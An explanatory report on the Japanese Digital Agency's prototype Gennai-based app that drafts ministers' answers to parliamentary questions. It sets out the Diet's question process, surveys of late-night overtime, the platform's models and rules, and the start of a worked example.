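# Japan's AI app for drafting answers to parliament

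## What did the Digital Agency start testing?

On 30 October 2026 Japan's Digital Agency, which leads the central government's digital work, launched a prototype app that drafts answers to questions from members of the Diet, the national parliament. The app also helps officials understand beforehand what a lawmaker wants to know. It runs on Gennai, the agency's generative AI platform for government staff. The agency is testing the app on real parliamentary business during the extraordinary Diet session that began on 5 October, and plans to begin full service with the ordinary session that opens in January 2027.

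An official who enters a lawmaker's question gets several draft answers within minutes, according to Jiji Press's *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026). A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to respond to instructions in writing, bases the drafts on past government answers and the minutes of Diet debates. It builds each reply piece by piece from patterns in its training text and any documents the user supplies, so a fluent sentence can still be false.

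The government was already using AI for Diet answers before this. In April 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told an upper-house committee that the government would use AI for the work and added, "I want to be among the first to use it", according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. By late May he had told a plenary session that Gennai drafted the answer he was giving, the Korean outlet Digital Today reported. Gennai also had an older app that only searches past questions and answers, which the agency presented in August in *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026). The new app covers all the desk work from the incoming question to a checked draft. Officials can still use the older tools.

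### Dates and numbers

Reported launch dates differ by a day. The Digital Agency's page *Government AI GENAI* gives 30 October, as does News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*, which relies on the Kyodo news agency. Jiji's English story came out on Monday 2 November. The summary site AiSeek gives 29 October in *Digital Agency offers prototype AI tool to help draft Diet answers* (2026), probably because of a time-zone error. Midnight on 30 October in Japan is 15:00 on 29 October in universal time, which is nine hours behind.

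The figure of 180,000 in nearly every report of the launch is the approximate number of government employees with access to Gennai as a whole. The agency says about 180,000 people across all ministries "are expected to have access" to generative AI during fiscal 2026, which runs to the end of March 2027. Many of them will never write a Diet answer. In the agency's first survey of Gennai, summarised in AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), 31.2 percent of respondents used the platform rarely or not at all. Neither Jiji nor 日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援* (2026), which has the fullest account of the announcement, gives the number of people using the answer app. The closest figure is the 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries and agencies who evaluated the app during development.

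According to 日本時事新聞, the agency wants to find out during the session whether the app is effective in real work, how easy it is to use and how good its output is, and will then revise it based on user feedback. The stated aim is to cut the time officials spend gathering information and writing documents, so that they have more time to think about the question and the policy behind it. Officials regularly work past midnight preparing answers.

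The trial covers only part of the session. The 222nd Diet opened on 5 October for 69 days, and Xinhua's *Japanese gov't decides to convene extra Diet session from next Monday* (2026) gave the expected last day as 12 December. The app arrived on day 26, after the set-piece debates at the start of the session, leaving 44 days of possible use, including weekends. The agency will then have about seven weeks at most to make changes before the ordinary session, which has to open in January.

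### The Diet and its sessions

The Diet has two chambers, the House of Councillors and the more powerful lower house, the House of Representatives. The constitution makes the Diet the highest organ of state power. The Emperor used that phrase when he opened the current session, according to the House of Representatives' record, *第２２２回国会開会式*.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, does not sit all year. Japanese reports usually identify a session by its number and type. An ordinary session opens every January, normally lasts 150 days and considers the budget for the fiscal year that starts in April. The Cabinet can call an extraordinary session at other times, typically in the autumn. A special session follows a general election for the lower house.

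The ordinary session of 2026 opened on 23 January and ended the same day because the prime minister dissolved the lower house for an election, according to 国会まるごとナビ's *第220回国会*, an unofficial guide to the Diet. After the ruling party's landslide in February, the Diet met in special session from 18 February for a planned 150 days, as Jiji reported in Adnkronos' *Japan's Diet to Start Special Session on Feb. 18* (2026). The lower house later voted to add eight days, taking the session to 25 July, according to Adnkronos' *Diet Session End Pushed Off to July 25* (2026). The 2026 budget debates, which in most years fall in an ordinary session, therefore took place in a special one. This is a reason to treat "from the ordinary session of January 2027" as a plan that depends on politics as well as software.

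Much of the detailed questioning happens in committees. Each chamber has standing committees, most of which cover the field of one ministry or a few. But members of the Budget Committees can ask about almost anything, because almost everything the government does costs money. A minister facing a Budget Committee may get questions on defence, rice prices and a party funding scandal in one afternoon, and the ministries have to prepare for all of them.

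### Why ministers answer, and how

In Japan's parliamentary system, the Diet chooses the prime minister and the Cabinet is collectively responsible to it. The constitution obliges ministers to attend when either chamber requires answers or explanations from them. Senior officials also speak in committee, mostly on technical detail. Until 1999 they could speak much more freely, as "government commissioners" who could answer in a minister's place. A law passed that year abolished the post to make politicians do more of the talking, but officials continued to write the answers.

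Questions take two forms. Written questions go through the presiding officer of the chamber to the Cabinet, which has seven days to reply or explain why it needs longer. The whole Cabinet approves the reply. The lawmaker cannot follow up on the spot but can submit another written question.

Oral questions are the ones people see on television. On 7 October, for instance, three members from three parties questioned Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in the lower house about her policy speech of two days earlier, and Takaichi, the finance minister and two other ministers replied (House of Representatives, *第２２２回国会 国務大臣の演説に対する質疑（代表質問 １日目）*, 2026). An oral answer does not need the Cabinet's formal approval, and in committee a lawmaker can follow up within seconds. The Digital Agency designed the answer app for oral questions. It has functions for the conversation with the lawmaker beforehand and for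 predicting follow-up questions, neither of which is needed for a written question.

### From question notice to spoken answer

One of the main bills before the current session would cut the consumption tax on food from 8 percent to 1 percent for two years from April 2027. Suppose an opposition member of a Budget Committee plans to ask the finance minister about it.

The member first sends the government a question notice (*shitsumon tsukoku*) giving the subject and who should answer. The parties have agreed on this custom, but no law requires it. Some notices set out the full question, while others are a single line, such as "the tax cut on food".

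A line like that is hard to answer, so officials contact the member or the member's staff for a question briefing (*mondori*, or *shitsumon reku*). They try to find out whether the member wants to know, for example, how the government will replace the lost revenue, whether small shops can reprogram their tills by April, or what happens to prices when the two years are up. The member may be open about it or may hold something back until the questioning in parliament. If the briefing goes badly, the ministry has to prepare for every reading of the question, which can take a whole evening.

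Meanwhile, officials have to decide which office will answer the question. Each ministry has staff who handle relations with the Diet, and they pass the notice to the bureau and section that know the subject. Lost revenue plainly belongs to the Finance Ministry, but the tills might belong to the economy ministry, which looks after small businesses. Offices do argue about this, and nobody starts writing until they settle it.

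The section that gets the question looks up what the government has said before. Diet proceedings since 1947 are searchable online, but the Digital Agency says officials have to try different combinations of keywords and still struggle to find what they need. For example, a search for "tax cut on food" will not find a 2019 answer about "reduced rates". Officials also collect lists of expected questions, budget figures and the texts of laws.

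Then an official writes the draft answer (*toben-an*). The part the minister will read aloud may be only a few sentences, with background papers attached. The official also prepares for follow-up questions (*sara-toi*) that the member may ask right after the first reply. For example, if the minister says the government will cover the shortfall without new borrowing, the obvious next question is where the money will come from.

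Other ministries with a stake have to agree to the wording. Part of the consumption tax goes to local governments, so here the internal affairs ministry would want to see any sentence about revenue. If it changes a phrase, the Finance Ministry has to look again. Within the Finance Ministry, the draft also goes from the section to the bureau and sometimes higher, and anyone who reviews it can send it back. Officials then brief the minister, often on the morning of the committee. The minister can read the text out, rephrase it or drop it, and the spoken answer is the one that counts afterwards.

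日本時事新聞 reports that the Digital Agency arranged the app's functions along this standard sequence, but the agency's launch document explicitly leaves reaching agreement with other ministries and settling the final draft inside the ministry to staff. Those two stages consist largely of people waiting for one another. The app can speed up the reading and writing in between, but it cannot make the internal affairs ministry reply sooner or affect when the lawmaker sends the notice.

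### Why old answers matter

Apolitical, a platform for public servants that has published a profile of Gennai, describes the task as writing an answer that is both accurate and consistent. Consistency matters because a minister in the Diet speaks for the government, and every word is recorded in the minutes. A lawmaker who finds that this week's answer differs from one given two years ago will read both aloud and ask which is true. The minister must then either explain a change of policy or withdraw a statement. An earlier answer does not bind a later minister the way a statute does, but departing from it is politically damaging, so ministries prefer to decide in advance whether to do so.

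The best-known case is a written answer from May 1981, in which the government said that Japan had the right of collective self-defence, meaning the right to help defend an ally under attack, but that the constitution did not allow Japan to use it. Governments kept that position for 33 years. Changing it required a formal Cabinet decision in July 2014 and set off a national argument that continued through the next year's Diet session.

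Few answers matter nearly that much. But an official drafting three sentences about tills cannot always know which phrase somebody will quote back in 2028, so officials search old minutes before they write. Where the government's position has not changed, the safest sentence is often one that a minister has already spoken. A model that rewords it to make it read more smoothly may change a commitment without anyone having decided to.

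## Why do officials work past midnight on answers to parliament?

During this year's budget debates, ministries finished their last draft answers at 1:27 in the morning on average, on the day the committee was due to meet. The Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, an office of the Cabinet Secretariat, published this figure in a survey on 14 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the survey covered 26 ministries and agencies from 27 February to 7 April, while the Budget Committees of both chambers were sitting. Officials could begin work on the last answers at 18:28 on average, 6 hours 59 minutes before the average finish.

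Officials' late nights have more to do with the last few questions to arrive, and the work needed to turn a notice into an approved answer, than with when most lawmakers send their questions. The average question notice arrived at 11:40 in the morning, and only 101 of 1,585 notices (6.4 percent) came after 18:00 on the day before the committee met.

### What the survey measures

For each day a committee meets, the bureau asks when it became possible to start on the last answer and when all the answers were finished. It then averages those times. Suppose a ministry has 20 questions for a Tuesday committee. Officials finish 19 answers by 20:00 on Monday, but the last question reaches the right section only at 19:00, and its answer gets final approval at 01:30. The gap between the two times for that day is six and a half hours, even though most staff may have gone home at 20:00.

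The seven-hour gap includes any time spent waiting for another ministry to reply, so it doesn't measure how long an answer takes to write. It also doesn't measure an official's working day, since an official who waited from noon for that last question worked much longer than seven hours.

The bureau's average notice time makes many notices look earlier than they are, because it includes those that arrived before 9:30 on the preceding working day and counts them as arriving at 9:30. In the bureau's survey of late 2022, the average was 12:18 for all notices and 14:27 for those that arrived in the 24 hours from 9:30 on the preceding working day.

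Weekends make an even bigger difference. The 2022 survey found a gap of 7 hours 2 minutes excluding weekends and holidays, and 9 hours 58 minutes including them. The main series uses the narrower method, which counts only times between 9:30 on the preceding working day and 9:30 the next morning, so it leaves out an answer finished on Sunday afternoon for a Monday committee. The wider figure presumably includes hours when everyone was asleep, and neither figure measures the labour that went into the answers.

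### What has changed since 2022

The bureau has published comparable figures for six sessions. The table combines this year's results with the bureau's reports on late 2022, spring 2023, late 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Period surveyed | Average notice | Notices after 18:00 the day before | Last start | All finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov–10 Dec 2022 | 12:18 | 6.5% | 19:54 | 02:56 | 7:02 |
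| 15 May–21 Jun 2023 | 11:04 | 3.2% | 18:26 | 01:42 | 7:16 |
| 13 Nov–13 Dec 2023 | 11:14 | about 2.5% | 18:26 | 01:31 | 7:05 |
| 5 Feb–31 Mar 2024 | 12:01 | 6.9% | 18:18 | 00:48 | 6:30 |
| 4 Feb–31 Mar 2025 | 11:30 | 4.1% | 18:32 | 01:48 | 7:16 |
| 27 Feb–7 Apr 2026 | 11:40 | 6.4% | 18:28 | 01:27 | 6:59 |

The one large improvement came between late 2022 and spring 2023, when the last start became 88 minutes earlier and the finish 74 minutes earlier. A separate count by the bureau found a similar shift in the upper house's Budget Committee, where the last start moved from 19:13 in late 2022 to 18:24 in March 2023. But late 2022 may have been an unusually bad session, which would make 2023 mostly a return to normal. The average last start was 18:46 in the extraordinary session of 2020 and, by the same method, 19:55 in late 2022.

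Since then the last start has stayed within a quarter of an hour. The gap has ranged from six and a half to seven and a quarter hours with no clear trend, and the average finish has never been before midnight.

Notices in 2024 came almost an hour later on average than in spring 2023, and more than twice the share arrived after 18:00, yet officials finished 54 minutes earlier. The average notice time therefore seems to be a poor guide to when officials go home, which is a problem for the common view that late notices explain the late nights. But six surveys are too few to settle much, and the sessions differ because only the last three cover the budget season, when the committees ask the most questions.

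This year's session was also unusual because Prime Minister Takaichi spent much less time than her recent predecessors in the Budget Committees' intensive deliberations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan PM's Presence at Diet Deliberations Drops Sharply* (2026). There were a third fewer notices than in 2025, mainly because the survey covered 40 days instead of 56. There were about 40 notices per calendar day, compared with 42 the year before.

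### Where the delays come from

Some of the delay occurs because the parties often agree only the day before that a committee will meet, and members can't send questions until they know about the meeting. In the 2025 survey, at least 385 of 2,358 notices were for committees scheduled the day before. Of those, 14 percent arrived after 18:00, compared with 5 percent of the notices that came on the last day for committees scheduled earlier.

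In 1999 the parties agreed that lawmakers should in principle give notice of their questions by noon two days before a committee meets. In 2014 they replaced this deadline with a promise to give notice "promptly", because so many committees were scheduled too late for the old rule to work, according to a November 2025 memo by the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party. The parties repeated the softer wording in 2023 and 2025. The party wrote the memo to correct the belief that the two-day deadline still applied. The party says its own members give notice for the Budget Committee by noon the day before, and that the government has never complained. In late 2022, only 163 of 864 notices would have met the 1999 deadline.

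Even a notice that arrives promptly may be too vague to answer. Some lawmakers' offices mark notices "no enquiries", so officials can't ask for clarification. In August 2023 a volunteer group of officials complained about this practice in *国会業務等の更なる効率化に向けた提言*, a set of proposals for making Diet work more efficient. They said it led to answers that did not fit the questions.

Officials also prepare for questions that nobody has announced. The 2022 survey compared the length of each lawmaker's speaking slot with the number of answers a ministry wrote for it, including answers to expected questions. Slot length explained only about 5 percent of the variation, so a ministry can't tell from the timetable how late its officials will work.

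The question briefing takes time too. When a lawmaker has questions on several subjects, officials from all the offices concerned often have to arrive at the same time. The 2023 group described people waiting in the corridor for almost an hour until the earlier briefings ended. Afterwards someone has to write up and register each question, and staff in each section stay at their desks until they know whether it is theirs to answer.

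In a 2018 survey by the bureau, all 17 ministries and agencies said they limited which departments had to stay on standby, depending on the next day's committees and questions. In nine of them, officials leaving a briefing went straight to the ministry's Diet office to write up the questions, or phoned them in, so that colleagues could start sooner.

The surveys don't divide the seven hours between search, writing, agreement with other ministries and approval, so it is hard to estimate how much time the app could save. The best clue is a timetable at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which the bureau described in its report on late 2022. The timetable sets three deadlines, counted from when staff circulate the list of questions: the ministry's central secretariat should approve an answer within an hour and a half, the minister's private secretary should approve it within three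 hours, and the section should submit it within four.

Under these rules, the official has 90 minutes to find the material, write the answer and get the secretariat's approval. The remaining two and a half hours are for further approval, corrections and submission. These times are targets set by a ministry that was trying to be fast, and the report does not give the share of answers that meet them. Even on this schedule, more than half the time comes after the secretariat has accepted a draft. Disagreement with another ministry would make that part longer.

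Finally, staff print the approved answers, put index tabs on them and assemble folders for the minister, sometimes in the middle of the night. One Digital Agency employee told the bureau that answering from a tablet had considerably reduced this work.

### Overtime, resignations and recruitment

According to Jiji's April report on the AI plan, 5,121 central government employees worked more than 100 hours of overtime in a month in fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025. The report also said 7,118 averaged more than 80 hours a month over two to six months. Japan treats both levels as warning signs for death from overwork.

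In offices whose workload depends heavily on outside demands, 6.7 percent of staff exceeded the 100-hour limit, down from 7.7 percent the year before. The share above the 80-hour average fell from 10.4 to 9.3 percent. These figures come from the August 2026 report to the Diet and the Cabinet by the National Personnel Authority, the independent body that makes recommendations on civil servants' pay and conditions.

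Ministries may exceed the overtime limits for urgent and important work such as disaster response. In offices with heavy outside demands, Diet business was the most common reason for exceeding them, at 20.5 percent, followed by budget and accounting work at 13.3 percent. Ending late nights over parliamentary answers would therefore help many people but leave most of the excessive overtime in place.

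One in five young career-track officials leaves within ten years of joining, although the share has fallen, according to a Jiji opinion piece, Adnkronos' *Giving Govt Workers Sense of Growth Would Benefit Japan* (2026). The volunteer group of 2023 cited staff surveys and blamed Diet work and the late nights it causes for many of the resignations. The personnel authority's 2026 report also lists complaints about pay, compulsory transfers to other parts of the country and promotion by year of entry. The Jiji piece concentrates on promotion and the chance to develop skills. Diet work is probably one reason young officials leave, but these sources don't show how many would have stayed without it.

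The authority says applications for both the career-track and general exams have begun to rise again after a long decline. In 2026, 8,425 people passed the general exam and there were 3.1 applicants for each of them, up from 2.9 a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Women Make Up 46.9 Pct of Japan Govt Noncareer Exam Passers* (2026). That is roughly 26,100 applicants, about the same as the 26,319 that the officials' group cited in 2023 as the lowest on record.

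### Remedies that don't need AI

The officials who wrote the 2023 proposals wanted six changes, none of them technically difficult:

- Schedule committees earlier.
- Stop requiring every minister to sit through Budget Committee meetings where only some of them will speak.
- Send notices by email instead of fax, and replace paper documents with electronic ones.
- Hold more question briefings online.
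- Stop marking notices "no enquiries", as a general rule.
- Make it quicker for officials to enter the Diet and lawmakers' office buildings.

The proposal about ministers is directly linked to late work. A minister who spends all day in committee can't be briefed until the evening, so officials stay for the briefing.

Committees are not being scheduled earlier. In the 2024 budget season, 13 percent of notices were for committees scheduled only the day before, and in the 2025 budget season the share was 16 percent. It was at least 6 percent in spring 2023, but that figure is less comparable because it comes from a quieter part of the parliamentary year. Ministries can do little about this on their own, because the parties in the Diet decide when committees meet. The personnel authority says it will ask the Diet for cooperation on problems that government offices can't solve themselves.

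Online briefings accounted for 7 percent of notices in late 2022, peaked at 10.4 percent in spring 2023 and fell unevenly to 5.2 percent in 2025. That year, officials went to see the lawmaker or the lawmaker's staff in person for 60 percent of notices, and most of the rest fell into a category that includes telephone calls. Officials almost always used that category for notices that came after 18:00, presumably because it was too late to arrange anything else.

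More than half of notices still arrived by fax in 2023, according to the officials' group. A lawmaker's assistant would typically write the questions in Word, print them and fax them to the ministry, where somebody typed them out again. Staff working from home could not see the faxes, and nobody could search their text. The bureau's surveys record when a notice arrives but not how, so they can't show whether fax use has changed.

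Some parts of the government now use less paper. The Digital Agency moved almost all its internal work on Diet answers to Microsoft Teams, where several people edit the same file and senior staff approve it in a group chat. The foreign and education ministries made similar changes in some of their offices. In June 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, explained to an upper-house committee why his ministry had stopped delivering paper documents to lawmakers' offices, a customary task that had fallen mainly on younger staff. J-CAST News also reported improvements in late-night overtime and emergency weekend work.

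The bureau's report on spring 2023 includes a survey from the previous winter of 3,495 staff who had done Diet work in their current posts. Asked which improvements they thought were in place, 27.3 percent named printing fewer copies, the most common answer. Only 20.3 percent said their office had cut the number of approval steps, and 19.9 percent said managers stepped in when offices could not agree. The approval chain can add hours to an evening's work, and a ministry can shorten its own part of it without asking the Diet.

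## What is Gennai and what does it run on?

Gennai is a website with more than 40 AI tools for government employees, including the app for drafting answers to parliament. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Japan's Government AI (GENNAI) ガバメントAI「源内」*, the Digital Agency calls it GENAI in English, from "generative AI", and pronounces it "Gennai". Its Japanese name, 源内, is also the given name of Hiraga Gennai, an 18th-century inventor.

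The answer app depends on Gennai for its users, its security rules and much of its funding. An official who pastes a question notice into the app has to follow Gennai's rules on confidential information.

### How it spread through the government

Digital Agency staff built the first version and opened it to their colleagues in May 2025. About 950 of the agency's 1,200 employees used it in the first three months, according to its August 2025 usage report. A trial in other parts of the government followed in January 2026. It had only a few hundred users, according to AiSeek's *「源内」、全府省庁約18万人を対象に大規模実証へ* (2026). The agency began connecting whole ministries in March, and in May it formally started a government-wide trial that lasts until March 2027.

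| Date | Who had access | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Digital Agency staff | 1,200 |
| January 2026 | Trial users in 19 ministries and agencies | A few hundred |
| 29 May 2026 | Staff of the organisations connected so far | 100,000 |
| Plan for fiscal 2026 | Staff of 39 organisations | 180,000 |

The finance and foreign ministries had access by 29 May, and the defence, education, health and economy ministries were due to join from June, according to the Digital Agency's May 2026 slides. The agency's rollout list also includes the Supreme Court and the secretariat of the House of Representatives, so some of the 180,000 work for the courts or parliament.

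The 180,000 figure covers all headquarters staff of the 39 organisations and some of their regional staff. According to the Digital Agency's March 2026 plan, Japan has about 590,000 national civil servants, including defence ministry staff, judges and Diet staff, so the trial covers roughly 30 percent of them. Neither the 100,000 nor the 180,000 is a count of people who use Gennai.

The government plans to start regular use of Gennai in fiscal 2027, taking the results of the trial into account, according to the internal affairs ministry's 2026 white paper. Each ministry will then have to pay for it from its own budget. The change comes on 1 April, partway through the ordinary session in which the answer app is due to enter full service. The current development project for the app ends in March.

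### Why the government wants it

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi gave ministers seven instructions, the first of which was to make full use of Gennai. She was speaking at a meeting of the AI Strategy Headquarters, the Cabinet's body for AI policy. She said that more than 100,000 government employees would be able to use Gennai from May, and that their work with it should show the public the value of "trustworthy AI". On 29 May the agency put the number at about 100,000.

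Four days after her instruction, the Cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan. The plan committed the government to using AI before asking the rest of the country to, and to having senior officials and managers take the lead. The Cabinet quoted an old Chinese saying, "begin with Kai", which means roughly that whoever proposes something should go first. The economic package of November 2025 had already described government use as the starting point for AI in Japanese society, according to the Digital Agency's January 2026 briefing for its AI advisory board.

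The agency's most practical reason for Gennai is that Japan's population is shrinking, which will leave fewer people to run public services. It also expects officials who use AI every day to make better policy for the industries they oversee, and it wants government contracts to give Japanese AI companies customers and feedback.

A supplementary budget provided 4.4 billion yen for the whole programme. The agency's project list does not include a separate cost for the answer app, which NTT Docomo Business is developing. KDDI, a telecoms company, runs user support, and NTT Data works on the platform's software.

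### The apps and the models

The most general tool is a chat, in which an official types a request and a language model replies. Most of the other apps prepare a model for one task by giving it fixed instructions and often a set of documents to search. For example, one proofreads text against the government's style guides, and another answers questions about the travel expenses system. A third extracts data from "god Excel" files, the Japanese nickname for spreadsheets laid out like paper forms, which are hard for software to read. The apps also include the older one that searches past Diet answers.

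Agency staff write most of the apps themselves so they can respond quickly to what officials need, but a contractor is building the answer app.

In November 2025, chat users could choose from Amazon's Nova Lite and two Claude models from the American company Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The Digital Agency's list of 20 February 2026 also included Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agency's August 2026 slides list Nova Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agency said it would continue to add and update models.

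The agency has worked with other suppliers too. In 2025 its own staff had an app that searched the web with Google's Gemini. That October the agency announced that it would give its employees OpenAI's models and might develop an app with the company, The Japan Times reported. It planned to offer the resulting services to other ministries once it was satisfied with the security. The August list of chat models includes none from OpenAI.

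The agency does not appear to have said publicly which model drafts answers to parliament. Its August slides list the answer app's developer and functions but not its model. The chat list does not identify the model either, because apps on Gennai can use different ones. The Japanese–English translator, for instance, runs on PLaMo, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks.

This makes the app harder to judge from outside, because researchers who don't know the model can't test it on old Diet questions. If the drafts improve between the trial and January, it will also be hard to tell whether the agency improved the app or switched to a newer model.

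### The Japanese models

In March 2026 the agency chose five Japanese companies' language models to try out on Gennai, and it signed the contracts in May. The models are NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, SoftBank's Sarashina3 mini, NEC's cotomi v3, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime. Some ministries are testing them during fiscal 2026 to see how well they suit government work.

The agency planned to invite bids in November 2026 for the Japanese models it will pay to use from fiscal 2027, and to choose among them using its own tests. Its general criteria for models include Japanese ability, knowledge of law and policy, handling of long documents, and how well a model avoids hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the model's sources. The government also wants to know whether models lean towards particular values, which matters because the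 tool drafts ministers' answers.

The agency says it will choose models on performance, wherever they come from, but it also promises to promote Japanese ones. If a foreign model writes better draft answers, the agency will have to decide how much quality it is willing to give up to support a domestic supplier. So far it has avoided that choice by offering several models side by side.

### Where the text goes, and what officials may enter

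Gennai runs on the Government Cloud, a set of commercial cloud services that meet the Digital Agency's technical requirements, with extra tools for managing them. According to a presentation by the agency's chief cloud officer, the approved providers in November 2025 were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Japanese company Sakura Internet was preparing to join.

The models process officials' text on this cloud inside Japan, and the data stays there, according to the Digital Agency's September 2026 slides. An official can therefore use an American model without sending a draft answer to a computer in the United States. The agency's contracts also forbid using officials' inputs or the models' replies to train or improve models.

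Officials may enter information up to "confidentiality level 2". Japanese ministries use three levels:

- Level 1 is information that the government would have no clear legal reason to withhold if somebody asked for it.
- Level 2 is information that the government could probably withhold under the freedom of information law, such as personal details or unfinished policy discussions, but that is not secret enough for level 3.
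- Level 3 is information that ministries have to handle as secret documents.

Level 2 covers a lot of ordinary office paper. *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024), an internal guide for ministries on using ChatGPT and similar tools, has a level 2 stamp limiting it to government staff, although its first answer only explains what generative AI is. Most draft answers are probably level 2 until the minister delivers them. Officials can't give Gennai secret defence or diplomatic papers, even when an answer relies on them.

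Level 2 is the upper limit, and each ministry sets its own rules within it on what staff may enter, so officials in different ministries working on the same answer may not be able to give the app the same material. Ministries must also follow a government-wide guideline on buying and using generative AI, which a committee of senior officials for digital policy revised on 12 June 2026. Each ministry has a chief AI officer who oversees its use of generative AI.

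The agency is also building a shared library of reference data, which it estimates will exceed 18 million pages. The library will include almost 80 years of the official gazette, in which the government publishes new laws and notices.

### Agents and their rules

On 20 October 2026, shortly before the answer app opened, the agency began introducing AI agents on Gennai. An agent is a language model with tools that let it carry out a series of steps, such as reading files, searching the web and running code.

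The first of two new services is agent chat, which ministries are receiving in stages. An official describes a job in ordinary Japanese, and the agent does it and produces the finished files. The second, Gennai Kobo ("Gennai workshop"), gives an official a personal space for building software and can run hundreds of steps in a row. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表*, the agency was aiming to introduce Gennai Kobo by about December. The article compares the two services to Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Code.

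Officials can also write a procedure as a "skill" for an agent to follow. A skill might contain the steps of a task, the documents to consult and the final checks. The agency plans to open a library for sharing skills between ministries by the end of March 2027, according to AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026).

One of the 24 planned categories in that library is Diet business, which includes draft answers, replies to written questions and checks against past answers. Officials may therefore use home-made agents for some of the work the answer app does, and for written questions, which the app does not cover.

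The government planned to use AI agents for more than 500 tasks by the end of the year, including drafting budget requests, according to Seo (2026), in *Japan to Introduce Autonomous AI in 500 Central Government Tasks This Year*, which cites the newspaper Nikkei. At the first workshop for officials, on 17 November, about 20 advisers from AI companies helped 34 people from 27 organisations build trial agents, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026).

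Along with the agents, the agency published the "Gennai standards", a set of rules for users, the managers responsible for Gennai in each ministry, and the agency's developers. Japan's AI Safety Institute helped write them. Officials must not copy AI output into official documents without checking it. They have to compare important facts with laws or other primary sources, and check calculations by another method. They may use only AI services that their organisation has approved.

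Another rule bars officials from using AI to infer beliefs that a person has not stated or to predict the person's future behaviour. It is unclear how this applies to the answer app, which predicts a lawmaker's follow-up questions. Predicting them from the subject of the first question seems harmless, but adding the lawmaker's old speeches to improve the prediction comes closer to what the rule forbids.

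Agents need extra precautions because a mistake in an early step can affect everything that follows, and a badly worded instruction can cause files to be deleted or overwritten. The standards require officials to back up important files and check the results. Anyone can use agent chat after accepting a warning. To use Gennai Kobo, officials must show that they understand the technology well enough, for example by passing a test, and a manager must confirm their access. They must not run anything they don't understand.

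The government pays by the amount of text that goes into and comes out of Gennai's models, so the standards also ask officials to write short instructions, leave out unnecessary documents and choose a model no more powerful than the task requires. But an official preparing a Diet answer at midnight has good reason to paste in another old answer or ask for another draft, since either may help.

### Open source and dependence on suppliers

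On 24 April 2026 the agency published part of Gennai's code as free, open-source software, mainly so that local governments could build similar systems. Companies may also adapt and sell it. A second version, planned for about February 2027, will add both agent services. Neither release includes the language models or the shared reference data. The agency will publish some of the apps but has not decided which, so outsiders may not be able to see how the answer app works.

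Ministries can use the code too. Each ministry can either use Gennai as a service from the Digital Agency or build, run and take responsibility for its own version.

The government doesn't want to depend too much on any one company or model, as part of what it calls "AI sovereignty". The digital policy plan that the Cabinet approved on 21 July 2026 defines the term as Japan's ability to make its own choices, replace a supplier and keep working if somebody cuts off a service. The agency is designing Gennai in separate parts so that it can change one without rebuilding the rest.

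Gennai still relies heavily on American companies. Amazon and Anthropic make all four models on the August chat list, and the agency built the main web application from software that Amazon published. Keeping the data in Japan protects it from some risks but does not stop a foreign company from withdrawing a model. The second open-source release should make it easier to run models on Sakura Internet's cloud instead.

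In fiscal 2027 the agency plans to develop a system that chooses between Japanese and foreign models according to the task, and can switch to another model if a supplier has an outage or leaves the market. The agency would need to test a replacement before relying on it for the answer app, because two models can write quite different answers from the same question and documents, and ministers have to stand by the wording.

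## How does the app turn a lawmaker's question into a draft answer?

On one screen, the app analyses the lawmaker's question, lists points to clarify at the question briefing, searches past answers and other documents, writes drafts, then checks them. 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest list of these functions, and Jiji's *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* adds a detail about writing styles.

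Neither article quotes a draft from the app, so this example uses a real question from April 2026. Officials answered it without the app, whose development began only that month. Everything the app does in this example is imaginary.

### A real answer sheet

On 14 April 2026 Chinami Nishimura, an opposition member of the lower house's Committee on Judicial Affairs, was due to ask the justice minister for a view on vacancies among assistant judges, who are in roughly the first ten years of their careers. The Justice Ministry's answer sheet (法務省, 2026) has the question at the top, followed by a reply of three short paragraphs and four pieces of reference material.

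In the reply, the minister would first say that judges do important work and that properly staffed courts matter for the rule of law. The minister would then decline to comment on the vacancies, because the Supreme Court hires assistant judges and the courts are independent. Finally, the minister would say that they believe the courts will keep hiring suitable people and trying to secure the staff they need.

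The minister would therefore answer a question about vacancies without giving a single number. Officials attached the numbers anyway:

| Year | Posts | Filled | Vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 897 | 715 | 182 |
| 2022 | 857 | 681 | 176 |
| 2023 | 842 | 676 | 166 |
| 2024 | 842 | 673 | 169 |
| 2025 | 842 | 660 | 182 |

There were as many vacancies in 2025 as in 2021, even though there were 55 fewer posts, because the number of assistant judges had also fallen by 55. (The text of the scanned sheet has the digits of the 2025 row out of order, but these three numbers fit the subtraction.)

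The other attachments come from the Diet's records. One is a resolution of April 2025, in which the committee asked the Supreme Court to keep trying to fill the posts and to consider cutting more of them. Another is a short answer from March 2016. The most useful is probably an exchange of 10 March 2023, in which committee member Takeshi Shina asked Justice Minister Ken Saito how a steep fall in applicants related to the growing number of vacancies. Saito declined to discuss the cause of the vacancies because hiring was the Supreme Court's responsibility. But he agreed that far fewer people wanted to enter the legal profession, and he admitted that the ministry's efforts to attract them had not yet been enough.

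### Before the question briefing

The official first enters the question notice. The question analysis function then sets out the main points and what the lawmaker wants from the answer.

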